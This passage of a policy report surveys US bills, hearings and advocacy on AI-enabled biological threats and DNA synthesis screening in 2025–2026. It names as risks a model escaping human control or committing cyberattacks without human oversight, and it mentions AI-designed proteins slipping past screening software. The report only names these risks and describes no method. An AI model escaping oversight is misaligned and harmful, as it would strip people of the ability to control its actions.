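The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction. A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed that as the latest action. The bill's evaluation program may have gained another sponsor in Senator Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who attended the 2023 hearing. A 2026 draft AI framework from her office has sections with the same headings as the bill's on the obligation to participate, penalties and the evaluation program.

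### S. 3952: one function among 17

Todd Young, the chair of the biotechnology commission, introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026 on February 26 with Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper. It succeeds the 2024 bill on the AI Safety Institute and would write CAISI into law as a center within NIST. The center would help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI systems.

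The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists 17 functions for the center. Function K is to examine safeguards against "unintended use" of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and energy-security threats, which presumably means uses the developer did not intend. Function N covers data standards for training models in biology and other sciences. Like the commission, the bill treats biology as both a hazard and a resource.

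The center would have to rely on public information and whatever companies chose to share, and the bill gives NIST no new enforcement powers. If a company marked its test results as confidential, only the company and the center could see them, though other agencies could receive aggregated information with identifying details removed. An ASPR official planning for an engineered virus might learn that some models gave worrying help, but not which ones. Companies may share more if they are promised confidentiality, but an exception for serious threats to public health would do them little harm.

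The 2024 version, S. 4178, got through committee and was printed as a reported bill that December (U.S. Senate, 2024), but the Congress ended before it became law. The new version was still in committee in August 2026, when the latest step listed on the tracking site Modern Action was an order for a star print, a corrected copy of the text.

### The House draft and the limit on state laws

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, who had led the House AI task force, and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would impose federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for a three-year halt to state laws on developing AI models. The 269-page draft would require audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

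The main duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, that arises in one of three ways: a model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or a model escapes human control.

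Most of this definition, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, also appears in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. But the California law refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the House draft refers to "assistance that is not publicly available". The difference matters for biology because a chatbot might help a novice a great deal by finding the right published papers, putting the steps in order and explaining a failed experiment. Under the House draft, a developer could argue that this help did not count because all the information was already public. The California law excludes information that is otherwise publicly accessible in a similar form, but its main test is how expert the help is.

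The draft covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so it would exclude biological design tools, however much computing power their developers used. It would also cover only developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue. Licensed private organizations would audit these developers and judge whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks.

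CAISI would again be the federal agency in charge, and its duties would include examining safeguards against the use of AI for biological and other weapons. The commerce secretary would have to consult the White House science office and the secretaries of energy, defense and homeland security about setting up CAISI. The bill does not require consulting the health secretary, although the Commerce Department could add other agencies. Romney's bill, by contrast, named the health department among the agencies its office would work with.

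House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Opponents objected to both its limit on state laws and the strength of its federal rules. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, House members introduced the separate, bipartisan FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from the larger draft, including its audits and transparency reports.

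The biological definition matters politically mainly because of state laws. A federal definition that matches California's makes it easier to argue that Congress is replacing state protections with equivalent ones. But if the federal definition is narrower, the three-year halt could leave some kinds of help with weapons not covered by any law.

### What the bills would do about a dangerous model

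If a company's own tests showed that its next general-purpose model, trained above the threshold, could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, the Romney bill would require the company to send its evaluation results to the Commerce Department, which could block the release. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could test the model itself but could not stop the company from selling it if the company cooperated. The House draft would have an auditor judge the company's safeguards, and S. 3952 would let the company decide whether to tell anyone.

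| Proposal | Models covered | Agency | Place of biological weapons | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Above 10^26 operations, general-purpose or built for one of the risk areas | New office in Commerce | One of the five risks the office could test for | Lapsed, January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | All above 10^26 operations | Energy | Not named | Referred to Senate Commerce, September 2025 |
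| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | No threshold, voluntary | CAISI, within NIST | One item in a list of 17 functions | In committee, August 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | General-purpose, above 10^26 operations | CAISI, with private auditors | First of three routes to catastrophic risk | Released June 2026, parts reused in the FRONTIER Act |

Biology has the strongest legal role in Romney's bill, where it is one of five risks that both trigger the office's oversight and limit it. The office could not require developers to test for anything else. Amodei had recommended the opposite in 2023, describing weapons tests as a base to which the government could later add tests for other concerns. Romney's limit would reassure members who feared that a weapons office would become a general AI regulator. It would also keep the office from requiring tests for the loss of control that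 worried Bengio and Russell, even if that became the greater danger.

Section 1654 of the Senate's defense bill also addresses the biosecurity risks of AI models, but only those the Pentagon buys. That narrow scope helps explain why a committee approved it while the bills that would impose duties on every developer stalled. H.R. 7058, the Foreign Adversary AI Risk Assessment and Diplomacy Act, appears from its title to concern AI in rival countries and diplomacy rather than duties for American developers.

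### The sponsors' records on biodefense

Most of the sponsors had worked on AI, commerce or defense policy. Obernolte, Young and Cantwell had already worked on AI policy in Congress. King was a member of the Armed Services Committee and co-chair of a commission on cyberspace (Office of Senator King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024)). Hawley and Blumenthal are former state attorneys general, and at the hearing they discussed AI largely as a consumer protection issue.

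Trahan, a sponsor of the PAHPA renewal, is the clearest exception. She worked on AI-enabled weapons and pandemic preparedness in the same year, but in separate bills. Although she knew both fields, she seems to have seen regulating models as a job for Commerce and preparedness as one for the health department.

Romney and Hassan are a partial exception. Both sat on HELP when it approved the AI study in the 2023 pandemic bill, but they had also led a homeland security subcommittee on emerging threats. Their bill cites the subcommittee's September 2023 hearing as evidence that the government might lack the powers it needed. It gives the work to Commerce, with the health department in a supporting role.

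### Whether biology made regulation easier

The two parties could agree to regulate biological misuse of AI because few people object to stopping a terrorist from making a virus. Many disputes over AI are about values, such as what counts as bias or misinformation, and Russell was careful to say at the hearing that he did not want a "Ministry of Truth". Romney's bill is evidence of the agreement on biological misuse. Two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent agreed on prison terms and a power to block products, which few members of either party would accept for AI in general.

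None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, which is a fair objection, but the bills are a poor test of the argument. Romney's bill had only two weeks before the end of a Congress, too little time for any committee to consider it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had more than a year, but it does not rely on biology, and its sponsors had worked together on AI before they heard Amodei. The dispute over the House draft was largely about state laws. According to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), members had also introduced dozens of other AI bills by September 2026, so a bipartisan bill on weapons still had to compete for attention.

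The committee better explains why the bills stalled. The Senate sent all three of its bills to the Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who introduced a bill to let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules, became its chair in January 2025. He had little reason to take up S. 2938, even though its subject was alarming. Proposals citing biological risk have done better when the duties fell on someone other than AI developers. The White House adopted DNA screening for buyers with federal research money, and the House passed a bill on voluntary screening standards.

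Democrats take over the committee in January 2027, and Cantwell would ordinarily become its chair. She is a sponsor of S. 3952, so the new majority may prefer a permanent CAISI with no power over developers. Supporters of stricter rules could start from Function K. They would need to add a right of access to models, which Hawley and Blumenthal have already drafted, and a power to act on test results, which they could borrow from Romney.

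## The witnesses, companies and advocacy groups that pressed Congress

The groups that campaigned for these bills also supplied many of the witnesses Congress heard. On December 17, 2025, the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology". The subcommittee investigates but does not write legislation, so it had no bill to vote on.

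### The December 2025 hearing

The Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* lists four people and their employers:

- Jassi Pannu, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security
- James Diggans, vice president for policy and biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience
- Matthew McKnight, general manager of Ginkgo Biosecurity, part of Ginkgo Bioworks
- Fiona Havers, who had led the CDC team that tracks hospital admissions for respiratory viruses.

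None of the four worked for an AI company, though Pannu, a physician, had developed AI-enabled diagnostics at Google. Diggans and McKnight represented companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Twist already screens its orders and competes with firms that may not, and Ginkgo sells systems for detecting pathogens.

The chair, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and physician, began with what AI could do for patients and then said the government must keep checking whether its safeguards were adequate. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) reproduces questions from three Republicans. Dan Crenshaw of Texas, who with Anna Eshoo had introduced the House version of the Markey–Budd assessment bill, asked how AI could be used for good. McKnight replied that tools that design new proteins can also help interpret a sample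 by predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does.

Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee asked about early warning signs of misuse. McKnight described a Ginkgo system that sequences DNA collected at places such as airports, and a tool developed with the intelligence agencies' research arm that assesses whether an organism has been engineered. Russ Fulcher of Idaho asked which parts of President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research would stop such threats, and what else Congress should do. Pannu pointed to the order's call for a law making DNA screening mandatory nationwide.

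The Republican majority chose these excerpts, so they show what it wanted to emphasize. None concerns duties on AI developers.

Democrats used their opening statements to attack Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The full committee's senior Democrat, Pallone, expressed "very real concerns" about AI-enabled weapons, but said he could not understand why Republicans would hold a hearing on "hypothetical future threats from AI" and none on the measles outbreak then under way in at least 13 states (Pallone, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, 2025). He moved to subpoena Kennedy, and the Republicans set the motion aside by 10 votes to 8 (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Republicans Block Subpoena to Hold Secretary Kennedy Accountable*, 2025).

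Yvette Clarke of New York, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that the country was less prepared for any pandemic, whether the virus was natural or came from AI (Clarke (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). Clarke and Pallone also criticized an executive order Trump had issued the week before, which threatened states that regulate AI, and Pallone said the order would increase biosecurity risks.

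Clarke's point is the all-hazards principle behind PAHPA, which is a good argument for funding hospitals and surveillance. It does not answer Fulcher's question, because screening DNA orders would take little money from either. Pallone's view matters more now than it did then, because he would ordinarily become the committee's chair in January 2027, when H.R. 10197, the House bill on DNA synthesis, will need a new sponsor to push it there. Pallone objected to the Republicans' priorities but took the danger seriously, so a screening bill might do better with committee Democrats if it moved alongside a PAHPA renewal.

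### Pannu's five proposals

Pannu (2025), in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, gave the subcommittee the hearing's most detailed legislative program. Pannu asked Congress to:

- authorize CAISI to define the narrow group of biological AI models that pose risks to society
- give CAISI the resources to track what chatbots, AI agents and automated laboratories can do in biology
- have the White House science office, OSTP, write a framework for controlling sensitive biological data
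- ensure that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) covers AI-designed organisms and toxins as it updates its biosafety rules
- pass a law on gene synthesis.

The first proposal covers biological models, which most of the bills on frontier AI leave out. Pannu said that the leading chatbot companies already test for biological uplift, although no federal law requires them to report the results. Developers of biological models, by contrast, often release them without even a basic safety assessment. CAISI would therefore list "capabilities of concern" and revise the list at least every six months. Pannu also wanted it to develop ways to evaluate these models before developers build them and again before release. The rules might require the developer of a model that could reliably design working viruses to keep its code or weights private.

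The NIH proposal responds to a gap in how laboratories judge risk. Current guidelines assume that a researcher chooses each genetic change, so a biosafety reviewer can ask what the change is meant to do. A generative model may draw on anything in its training data, and nobody may know why it produced a particular design. Pannu cited researchers who had recently synthesized working, AI-generated genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In January 2024 the biotechnology commission's staff had said that nobody had shown that risky AI-generated sequences would work. The bacteriophage experiment shows that AI can write a complete viral genome that functions, but not that a risky one would, since these viruses do not infect people.

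Pannu and colleagues had drafted five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4, with tighter controls at each level. The strictest level would cover information such as detailed maps of how genetic changes in a pandemic pathogen alter its behavior, and approved scientists would work with it inside secure computing environments. Some researchers would wait longer for data, but Pannu said that scientists already accept similar limits on health records and that only a narrow range of data would be restricted.

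Pannu also urged Congress to pass the Web of Biological Data legislation and described its access controls as a way to prevent misuse. Pannu's levels would specify the protection against weapons that the commission had left vague.

Pannu wanted a single agency in charge of gene synthesis and suggested either the Commerce Department or the health department. Tom Inglesby, the director of Pannu's center, had proposed in 2023 that ASPR write Congress a report on the risks of AI. Two years later, none of Pannu's five proposals gave ASPR a role, and the center was directing Congress toward CAISI for most of the work on AI models.

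### The House Science hearing

On September 16, 2026, the House Science Committee's investigations subcommittee held a hearing with a different emphasis, "Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity: Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race". The committee's Democrats list three witnesses: Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins. No company sent a witness, and the hearing's title mentions competition but not AI.

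The subcommittee's chair, Rich McCormick, was a sponsor of H.R. 3029, the bill on voluntary screening standards. He and Brian Babin, the full committee's chair, wrote to the Energy Department, NIH and the National Science Foundation about their biotechnology research and its security, according to the House Science Committee's *Babin, McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security*. Before the hearing, Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, reported that the committee wanted to know whether agencies had carried out the biotechnology commission's recommendations and what new powers they needed.

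In a February piece for AEI, Franz had already made a case that suited the committee. Franz argued that industry resistance was not the obstacle to mandatory screening, and that a rule covering every American customer would also reach Chinese companies that want to sell in the United States, the world's largest market. Gronvall was more cautious about how much screening could achieve.

The Energy and Commerce hearing started from AI misuse, and the Science hearing from a race with rivals. But both included a biosecurity expert from Johns Hopkins, and DNA synthesis was a central concern for at least two witnesses at each.

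### The open letter of June 2026

On June 3, 2026, two think tanks published a letter urging Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* names the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) as its primary organizers. Fortune (2026) describes FAI as conservative-leaning and the Institute for Progress as nonpartisan. The institute had endorsed the Markey–Budd assessment bill three years earlier.

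The full list that FAI published includes people who rarely sign anything together:

- **AI:** Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer.
- **Biotechnology:** Emily Leproust, the chief executive of Twist, the heads of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies and the screening company Aclid, and David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design.
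- **Security:** Christine Wormuth, a former Army secretary who now runs NTI, the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, and Gerald Parker and Beth Cameron, who had both led work on biological threats at the White House.

Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and a prominent sceptic of claims about AI, also signed. So did several virologists who work on dangerous pathogens and Richard Ebright, a co-founder of Biosafety Now, which campaigns for stricter control of such research. The Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) quotes Ben Brooks, another signatory, calling the group "unusual bedfellows".

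The signatories wanted DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to check sequences and customers before filling orders. They also asked suppliers to record orders and sequence data, so investigators could trace a threat to its source even if no single piece of DNA had looked suspicious. S. 3741, the main Senate bill, does not explicitly require such records. The signatories wanted Congress to act in its current session and suggested that states consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

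They wrote that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, but that the evidence about present-day danger was "genuinely mixed". They added that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. This allowed Amodei, who had warned senators about biological misuse in July 2023, to sign the same text as Kapoor.

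The duties proposed in the letter would all fall on companies that make DNA or synthesis machines, and none on the AI companies whose leaders signed it. Fortune noted that the AI companies' own technology had helped create the threat. The choice is reasonable because a check on orders works whichever AI model a person used. Several DNA companies also signed, so the AI executives were not simply passing a burden to an unwilling industry. Amodei had also asked the Senate in 2023 for mandatory tests of AI models.

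The letter required nothing of the AI companies, and their safety tests remained voluntary. It is good evidence that their leaders take biological misuse seriously, but weak evidence that they would accept rules on their own models. The organizers would probably have lost some signatures if they had demanded model testing, because the signatories agreed far more about DNA than about AI.

### The endorsers of S. 3741

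Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had already gathered a similar, smaller coalition for S. 3741, which would require suppliers to screen orders and customers. In February 2026, Cotton's office named six endorsers: the biotechnology commission, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Twist, Aclid, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo. Others announced their support separately. The table groups them by type and shows how much each relied on AI to justify the bill.

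| Type | Organizations | Role of AI in their public case |
|---|---|---|
| Established biosecurity bodies | NTI, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Neither mentioned it in its statement of support |
| Biotechnology firms | Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies, Ginkgo, Aclid | The sponsors' announcement lists the firms without quoting them |
| Research and science policy groups | Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Federation of American Scientists | The federation mentioned it briefly, as one reason biology is changing faster |
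| AI policy groups | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Its main argument |
| AI developers | Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs | They endorsed the bill together with several on biological data |
| Congress's advisory body | National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | Its 2025 report cited AI protein design as a reason for new oversight |

The Federation of American Scientists praised the bill but did not use the word "endorse". Evans and colleagues, writing for the federation, were most interested in the requirement that the White House assess federal biosecurity oversight within 90 days. They complained that the government had spent decades adding rules after each crisis but had rarely evaluated them.

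The established biosecurity organizations supported the bill with arguments that would also have applied before ChatGPT. NTI praised it for reducing risk in the near term, creating a place to develop and test security tools, and consolidating scattered oversight. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) stressed that many leading American firms already follow the standards the bill would require.

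Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) centered its case on AI. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that almost no binding federal standards stop someone from designing a pathogen with AI's help and ordering the DNA by mail (Rocco, in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*). In its two-page brief, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), the group put the number of people who can already engineer pandemic viruses at about 100,000 and warned that AI could raise it dramatically. That estimate is useful for judging what AI might change, but it doesn't measure how many of those people would want to cause harm.

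The difference in emphasis probably helped the bill, because senators could support it for ARI's reasons if they were worried about AI, or for NTI's if they thought the AI threat was exaggerated. The bill's endorsements cannot show how much concern about AI contributed to its support, since most of the biosecurity groups had wanted mandatory screening anyway.

### How far the two constituencies overlap

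Many of the same people and institutions are among the witnesses, signatories and endorsers, so the lists are not entirely separate signs of support. Diggans testified in December 2025 for Twist, which endorsed S. 3741. Diggans also signed the open letter and chairs the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry group that developed voluntary screening.

Diggans also co-authored a study in *Science*, led by Microsoft researchers, on whether AI could defeat screening software. As Franz describes it, the team used protein design tools to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, and the software used by DNA companies missed some of them. After the developers improved their software, it caught all but about 3 percent of the problematic sequences in later tests. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed the letter as well. Microsoft and Diggans's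 company had worked on the problem together before they lobbied on it.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has a similarly large presence. Inglesby testified to a HELP subcommittee in 2023, endorsed S. 3741 and signed the letter, and Pannu spoke at the December hearing. The center also produces some of the policy analysis. Hopkins, who works there, attributes the momentum behind screening to bipartisan security concerns, industry support and biosecurity incidents.

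Some of the biotechnology commission's supporters have ties to it. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, was its first chair, so Ginkgo's endorsement of a bill based partly on the commission's work is hardly independent. Sam Weiss Evans, one of the federation's three writers, represented the commission at a Capitol Hill discussion titled "Biosecurity and Innovation in the Age of AI". According to NTI, Diggans and the commission's chair, Senator Todd Young, also took part. Congress created the commission to advise it, but by 2026 the commission was also encouraging newsletter readers to advocate for its bills and inviting them to submit endorsements.

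AI gave Congress a new reason to listen to several advocates who had already worked in government or testified before it on older biological concerns. Dean Ball of FAI, who signed the letter, had worked on the overdue revision of the federal screening rules while in the Trump administration. Parker and Jaime Yassif, then at NTI, had testified together about laboratory safety to the House subcommittee on the coronavirus pandemic, according to NTI. Both later signed the letter.

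Another link is the funder Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025 and has paid for work on both AI safety and biosecurity for about a decade. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna fund it. Its grantees have included the Johns Hopkins center, NTI's biosecurity program and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. It has also been a major funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies to work on AI and biotechnology.

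Critics see a risk that one donor's priorities will reach Congress through several apparently independent groups, and the risk is real, especially in offices without technical staff. But fellows work for the offices that take them, and NTI and the Johns Hopkins center had worked on biological threats for years before Open Philanthropy existed. Shared funding helps explain why biosecurity and AI safety groups know each other and use similar arguments, but it does not show that a funder wrote any of the bills. The DNA manufacturers also had their own commercial reasons to support screening.

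Training programs now combine AI safety and biosecurity. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists announced a group of AI safety fellows chosen from 3,700 applicants. Their policy work ranges from evaluating frontier models to strengthening biosecurity.

### The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former officials and legislators founded in 2014, is much less visible in the campaigns on AI. It recommends how the government should prepare for biological threats and is separate from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

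It is unclear when the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel that began work eight years before the release of ChatGPT, first took up AI. In September 2025 its executive director, Asha George, was still testifying on an older subject, agroterrorism (attacks on crops, livestock and food), before a House Homeland Security subcommittee, according to the commission's *Commission Executive Director Dr. Asha M. George to Testify Before House Subcommittee* (2025). George did not sign the June 2026 letter, and the sponsors of S. 3741 did not name the commission as an endorser, though it may have supported screening elsewhere.

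### The division within biodefense

The clearest division is within the biodefense world, between biosecurity specialists and the groups that depend on PAHPA's programs, such as hospitals and microbiologists. The specialists, including those at NTI and the Johns Hopkins center, work readily with AI companies and AI policy groups and want many of the same measures. The other groups mostly do not take part, and no hospital association or organization of state health officials signed the June letter.

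Their absence makes sense, because hospitals gain nothing directly from a rule on DNA suppliers, and biosecurity specialists gain little from an extra hospital grant. Inglesby is one of the few people active on both issues. He signed the letter and spoke at a 2026 panel on PAHPA. Democrats on Energy and Commerce separated the issues in much the same way in December 2025, when they treated AI as a distraction from hospitals, vaccines and measles.
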